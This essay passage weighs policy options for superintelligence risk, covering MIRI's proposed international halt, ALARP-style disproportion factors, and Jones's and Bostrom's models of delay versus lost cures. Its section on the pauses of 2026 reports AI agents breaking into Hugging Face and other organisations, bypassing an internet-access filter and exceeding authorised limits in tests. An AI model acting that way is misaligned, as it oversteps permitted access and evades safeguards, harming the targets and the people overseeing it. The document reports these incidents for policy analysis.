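The conditions are vague. For example, the statement sets no threshold for how many scientists make a consensus. By almost any definition there is none today, since about half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The second condition, public support, has little to do with the size of the risk. A system that every expert considered safe would remain illegal if the public disliked it. That may be right on democratic grounds, because the decision affects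 everyone.

A more serious objection is that scientists might be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe until someone has built it. Supporters can answer that researchers could learn a great deal from weaker systems. But the same paper, which argues for an international halt, says that much tougher problems are likely to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, evidence from weaker systems might never be enough, and a conditional ban could become permanent.

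### The terms of an international halt

The paper is by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about AI takeover. They describe how governments could enforce such a ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition, which would limit AI development in several ways:

- It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.
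- It would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.
- It would restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect.
- Anyone with computing power above that of 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

People could keep using existing AI systems, and developers could still build specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars. To detect cheating, governments would trace existing chips, inspect data centres and interview researchers. They could punish violators with sanctions and then with unspecified "other means" of disrupting their work.

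The MIRI researchers think the halt could last decades. They suggest lifting it once scientists have a years-long record of solving problems in getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, agree on which methods work, and can run a cautious project under global monitoring.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of proposals addressed to the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, suggested the same limit of 10²⁴ operations. The main difference is that one international laboratory could exceed the limit once its researchers and world leaders had good evidence that this was safe. Whoever wants to build the system would bear the burden of proof, as the dutyholder does in Edwards.

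The MIRI paper calls a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. It says that industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. ONR's figures roughly support this. A 10% chance over a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 100 times ONR's limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people. Extinction would kill 80 million times as many people as an accident that kills 100.

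The MIRI researchers describe the plan as an attempt to balance costs and benefits, so it is not an argument for an infinite factor. They acknowledge that destroying the world's AI chips and dismantling their supply chain would be safer, because a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They let the chips remain so that people can keep using today's systems. An infinite factor would make that compromise unlawful, because destroying the chips would lower the risk further.

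They also recognise that a ban might not minimise the total risk. Leaders might have to compare the danger of a secret project with the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Suppose open development had a 10% chance of causing extinction and a secret, hurried project had a 40% chance. Keeping the agreement would be safer if the chance of someone completing such a project were below 25%.

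### Objections to the halt

The ban on research may be harder for some readers to accept than the limit on computing power. The MIRI researchers defend it with an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about 15 months a run at the legal limit would match one four times as large, roughly the size of run that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. After three years, monitors would have to watch groups of chips 27 times smaller to get the same protection, so the limit of 16 chips would fall below one. This is a strong argument that a cap on computing cannot work for long by itself. But the plan then depends heavily on controlling what thousands of researchers think about and tell one another, which is much harder to verify than the location of a chip.

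A country could instead stop alone. The paper estimates that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If that is right, pausing alone would do little to lower the total risk, however large the disproportion factor.

Another alternative is to pause briefly and then have AI systems do the research needed to make their successors safe. The MIRI researchers admit that this might work but call it "an irresponsible gamble". They argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to use. These are good reasons not to rely on the plan, but they do not show that a halt of several decades would be safer, which also depends on how well governments could enforce it.

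The power to enforce it could also be abused. Keeping track of chips and researchers would help an authoritarian government, and the council in charge would begin with two members, the United States and China. The MIRI researchers reply that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence (one that did what its makers intended) could give unrivalled power to whoever built it first, perhaps between one and ten people. But that reply depends on alignment being solved, and elsewhere the researchers argue that developers are not on course to solve it in time. The risk of war should count too, because if "other means" included an attack on a country with nuclear weapons, the safeguard would itself create a catastrophic risk.

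The paper concedes that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. It proposes starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement. The first steps would be less burdensome that way, but countries would have more chips to hide with each year of delay.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have accepted much smaller sacrifices. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, drops that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

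The change is not entirely new, since Miotti had already complained that policies of this kind let a company break its commitments if it thought a competitor was creating an unacceptable risk. The new condition is also a version of the exception for total risk, because a pause may not make anyone safer if it only lets a rival overtake. Its weakness is that Anthropic judges the size of its own lead, and other companies could apply the same reasoning to Anthropic.

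Companies did pause later in the year. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then suspended some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

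OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

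These pauses were responses to security failures and test results, not to estimates of the chance of extinction. That made them easier to justify, because engineers could see what had gone wrong and check whether they had fixed it. A company that paused because of a 5% survey estimate would have no comparable way to know when to restart.

A finite disproportion factor could still require more than the companies have offered. Suppose a two-week pause costs a developer £1 billion. If each life is valued at £2 million and the factor is ten, the pause would be compulsory if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 160 million. The developer's best defence would be to show that rivals would cancel out the benefit, because then even an infinite factor would not require it to pause.

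## Benefits lost by delaying superintelligence

A two-week pause costs an AI developer money. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, patients might also die because of the pause, but the ALARP test doesn't count those deaths.

### Whose costs count

Under HSE's rules, a dutyholder may count only the costs it bears itself, but it must count every reduction in risk to workers, the public and the wider community as a benefit. A power company that shuts down a reactor to fit a safeguard can therefore count its lost profit as a cost, but not the disruption to households left without electricity.

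Even the dutyholder's own losses may count for less than it expects. If a measure only postpones production, HSE lets the dutyholder count little more than the interest on the delayed income as a cost. HSE's example is an oil platform that stops for safety work and can still extract the oil afterwards. Suppose an AI developer launched a product a year late and then earned the same £10 billion. At the 3.5% discount rate in HSE's checklist, the delay would cost it about £350 million. The developer could reasonably answer that AI systems go out of date and that it would never recover income lost to a rival.

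ONR likewise does not count sacrifices outside the dutyholder's own undertaking in the ALARP balance. For now, it also excludes national aims such as decarbonisation. ONR can consider the wider public interest when it makes permitting or enforcement decisions, but this discretion does not change what the dutyholder must do.

Benefits to society count earlier, in deciding whether to tolerate a risk at all. ONR, following HSE, defines tolerability as society's willingness "to live with a risk so as to secure certain benefits". Electricity is a reason to tolerate nuclear power, but it does not excuse an operator from fitting a safety valve. By the same logic, a cure for cancer could count in favour of allowing superintelligence, but not against a particular safeguard.

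### Whether to count what society loses

This division works well for reactors because a safeguard rarely deprives society of most of a reactor's electricity, and other power stations can usually cover a shutdown. With superintelligence, delay is one of the main safeguards, and society goes without the entire benefit while the delay lasts. A regulator who counted only the developer's lost income could order a ten-year delay without considering anyone who might have been cured. The developer's profit is a poor measure of that loss, because a company captures only part of what a cure is worth to patients.

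The main argument for keeping the present rule is that the dutyholder would estimate the lost benefits itself and has a strong incentive to exaggerate them. As in Pascal's mugging, a developer could promise something as large as an end to ageing, and that claim would outweigh almost any safeguard even though nobody could check it. The developer could also use the same promise to refuse one safeguard after another, even if most of them would not delay the cure.

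These objections are convincing for audits, security measures and other safeguards that cause little delay. They are weaker for a halt of several years, because ignoring the patients would then mean ignoring much of what is at stake. A legislature could decide whether to impose long delays at the tolerability stage, where benefits to society already count, and leave the ordinary test unchanged. It would then need some idea of how much risk those benefits could justify.

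### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. The model appeared in an economics journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Each year of running the AI raises consumption by a share g and carries a probability δ of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6.

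With growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1%, the first year costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and brings a gain of 10%, so people should run the AI. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, and they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, the same measure of risk aversion that Weitzman called η:

- If γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is about one in three.
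- If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%.
- If γ is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of about 2%.

If the annual risk is 2% instead, the first year's loss is 12% and its gain is only 10%, so they should never start in any of the three cases. Jones describes the 1% and 2% figures as "completely made up".

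In a second model, adopting the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. If people survive, either growth rises from 2% to 10% a year or consumption immediately becomes infinite. The AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which adopting the AI is worthwhile.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
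|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because wellbeing approaches a limit as consumption grows. With γ at 2, a year of life scores 6 at today's consumption and 7 at infinite consumption. Ordinary growth would deliver part of that improvement without AI.

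Longer lives make a much larger difference than growth. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, so its value does not fall as people get richer. If γ is 2 or more, nearly all of the case for accepting a large risk comes from medicine.

Jones does not use a disproportion factor. Applying a factor of ten to the risk would divide every figure in the table by ten. With γ at 2, growth and longer lives would justify a risk of up to 29% without the factor and up to 2.9% with it. If the AI researchers' median of 5% were entirely a risk of extinction, it would be below the first limit but above the second.

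In the model, a 10% chance of extinction is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks. He compares adopting AI with never adopting it, but notes that waiting until the risk is lower may be best. In a blog post also called *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to pauses. He later reported a mistake in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is better in at least some cases.

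### Bostrom's case for people alive now

Bostrom's (2026) argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* centres on longer lives. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe for the people in it. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist.

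His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

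The 97% limit comes mostly from the assumed length of life. If a successful superintelligence had only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 more years, and they otherwise still had 40, they would have 176 years left on average after success, and the acceptable risk would still be 77%. Both limits assume that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the next one, so anyone who doubts this has reason to distrust them.

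Comparing an immediate launch with never launching also leaves out the option of waiting. In Bostrom's next model, safety work reduces the risk each year while people continue to die of other causes. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the annual chance of death before superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ is the chance afterwards (1 in 1,400), and r is the speed of safety progress. The waiting times in the table are Bostrom's, and the second column follows from his formula.

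| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety work is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Bostrom also tries a version that discounts the future and assumes that life will be twice as good after success and that people are somewhat reluctant to gamble with their remaining years. In that version, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait just over a year and launch at a risk of about 18%.

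All these delays are too short because the model assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year. That would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, whereas Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. The higher rate gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but real deaths happen mostly in old age, so far fewer of today's people will die in the next few years than the model implies. With a death rate of 0.75% a year, the launch threshold in the second row falls from 19% to 6%. Someone who started at a risk of 20% would then wait up to 11 years instead of eight months, though the aging of today's population would shorten that somewhat.

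Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to be most productive once researchers have the finished system to study, and he would use test results to decide when to end the pause. But he warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. Chip makers might also keep improving hardware during the pause, which would make progress afterwards sudden and more dangerous. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

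### Critics of the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future people and most of what living people care about. He guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is plausible, and Bostrom notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years.

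One commenter on an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If they had, humanity might already be extinct. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth and wants to see what it implies. He adds that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever exist.

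Bostrom is probably right about governments. But a government that gave each future person even a small fraction of the weight it gives a living person could reach very different conclusions, because there could be so many more future people.

### The break-even point for a year's delay

A simpler calculation, which is not from Jones or Bostrom, shows how much a one-year delay must reduce the risk of extinction to save lives on balance. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the 8 billion alive. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 60 million deaths. The delay would save more lives than that if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The result is the same if cures take ten years to reach patients after the launch, because delaying the launch by a year still delays the cures by a year.

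The assumption that AI would prevent every death is very generous. If it prevented only a tenth of them, the break-even point would be 0.075 points.

Counting years of life also lowers the break-even point, because most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose a cure would give each of them another 10 years, while the average person alive has 40 left. People would then lose 600 million years of life from a year's delay and 320 billion from extinction, so the break-even point would be about 0.19 percentage points.

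| What a year's delay costs | Break-even cut in extinction risk | Share of a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million lives | 0.75 points | 15% |
| 6 million lives | 0.075 points | 1.5% |
| 600 million years of life | 0.19 points | 3.8% |
| 60 million years of life | 0.019 points | 0.4% |

If superintelligence ended ageing as well as disease, the third row would return to 0.75 points. The people who died during the delay would each lose about 1,400 years of life, but so would everyone killed by an extinction.

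The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is below the first row's break-even point, so on that row even a delay that eliminated the whole risk would lose more lives than it saved. On the other rows, a delay could still be worthwhile. A longer delay would have to lower the risk by more. A 30-year halt, in line with the decades the MIRI researchers have in mind, would need to lower it by 22.5 percentage points on the first row and 2.25 on the second. These researchers consider the risk much greater than 5%, so they could believe that a halt would meet the first requirement, but someone who believed the survey median could not.

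On these numbers, a safeguard against extinction could be grossly disproportionate. A year's delay that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation. If the delay also led to 60 million deaths, the ratio of lives lost to lives saved would be 75, well above a factor of ten. With 6 million deaths, the ratio would be 7.5, and a regulator using a factor of ten would have to require the delay.

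Counting patients also means that a short pause must reduce risk by more to be justified. With a factor of ten and the developer's £1 billion as the only cost, a two-week pause was compulsory if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 160 million. If the pause also delayed cures by two weeks, it could lead to 2.3 million deaths, and would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 3,500 to break even.

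### Future people and long delays

Bostrom now summarizes his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* as showing that, if future people count, even very long delays in technology can in theory be best when they lower existential risk. Extinction would prevent a good future that a delay would only postpone.

Suppose humanity could survive for a million years at its present size. If superintelligence were delayed by a year, humanity would lose at most one year of the better life it might bring, or a millionth of that future. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in a million, which is 1/7,500 of the break-even reduction of 0.75 percentage points.

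Other dangers limit this argument. If war, pandemics and other threats had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to keep the total risk from rising. Binder (2021) weighed these two kinds of risk against each other in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

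Some of Jones's results seem to contradict the 2003 argument. With γ at 2, giving the future much more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings infinite consumption but no medical benefit. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. These results differ from the 2003 argument because Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it. A permanent ban would withhold longer lives from everyone who came later, whereas a one-year delay would withhold them for only a year. Someone who cares about future people therefore has a strong reason to accept a temporary delay, and also to worry, as Bostrom does, that it might become permanent.

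### A factor on only one side

Gross disproportion was a rule for weighing lives against money. If a regulator applied a factor of ten to a year's delay that resulted in 60 million deaths, the delay would be compulsory whenever it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 0.075 percentage points. At that threshold, the delay would save 6 million lives in expectation but result in 60 million deaths.

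The rule's result also depends on which deaths the regulator counts as the risk. A campaigner for patients could treat the delay as the dangerous activity and apply the factor of ten to the deaths it caused. The delay would then have to lower the chance of extinction by 7.5 percentage points. That is a hundred times the reduction required when the factor is applied to deaths from extinction, even though both sides agree on every fact about AI and medicine.

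HSE has noticed a smaller version of this problem. A safeguard that prevents an explosion also saves the cost of rebuilding the plant, and HSE normally subtracts that saving from the cost of the safeguard. But if the plant serves a safety purpose, such as treating hazardous waste, the dutyholder may have to count the saving as a safety benefit. The disproportion factor then multiplies it, and HSE admits this can bias the result towards safety. An AI system that cured diseases would also serve a safety purpose, but the factor would not multiply the cures lost by delaying it, because they would be counted on the cost side.

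One defence of the one-sided factor is that the developer should bear the burden of proving its system safe enough, because it creates the danger, profits from it and holds most of the evidence. Another is that a mistaken delay can be ended, but a fatal launch cannot be undone. These are good reasons for caution about the estimates, but they do not fully justify ignoring the benefits lost through delay. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since patients who die waiting cannot benefit from a later launch. The promised cures are as uncertain as the danger. A regulator could account for both uncertainties by using a high estimate of the risk and a low estimate of the benefits, without multiplying either by ten.

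The argument from consent is stronger. A surgeon's patient has agreed to the risk, but a company that launched superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, whether or not they had agreed. If it delayed, disease would kill many of the same people, but the company would not have killed them. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, and a disproportion factor above one roughly expresses that difference.

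Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. When a commenter raised a similar point about the surgery comparison, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the odds can inform it.

A majority vote would not mean that everyone had consented. In Bostrom's analysis, old, ill or poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, and Jones finds that people with low incomes should be more willing to gamble. A young and healthy majority could therefore make dying patients wait, and a majority in favour of launching could expose a minority to a risk they had refused.

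The argument from consent supports a large disproportion factor when a company decides for itself whether to endanger people who have had no say. The argument is weaker when a legislature decides on behalf of both the patients and the people who might die in a catastrophe. The legislature could still reasonably count a death caused by AI as worse than a death from disease. But if it used a factor of ten, it would have to explain to the patients why it counted ten of their deaths as equal to one death caused by AI.
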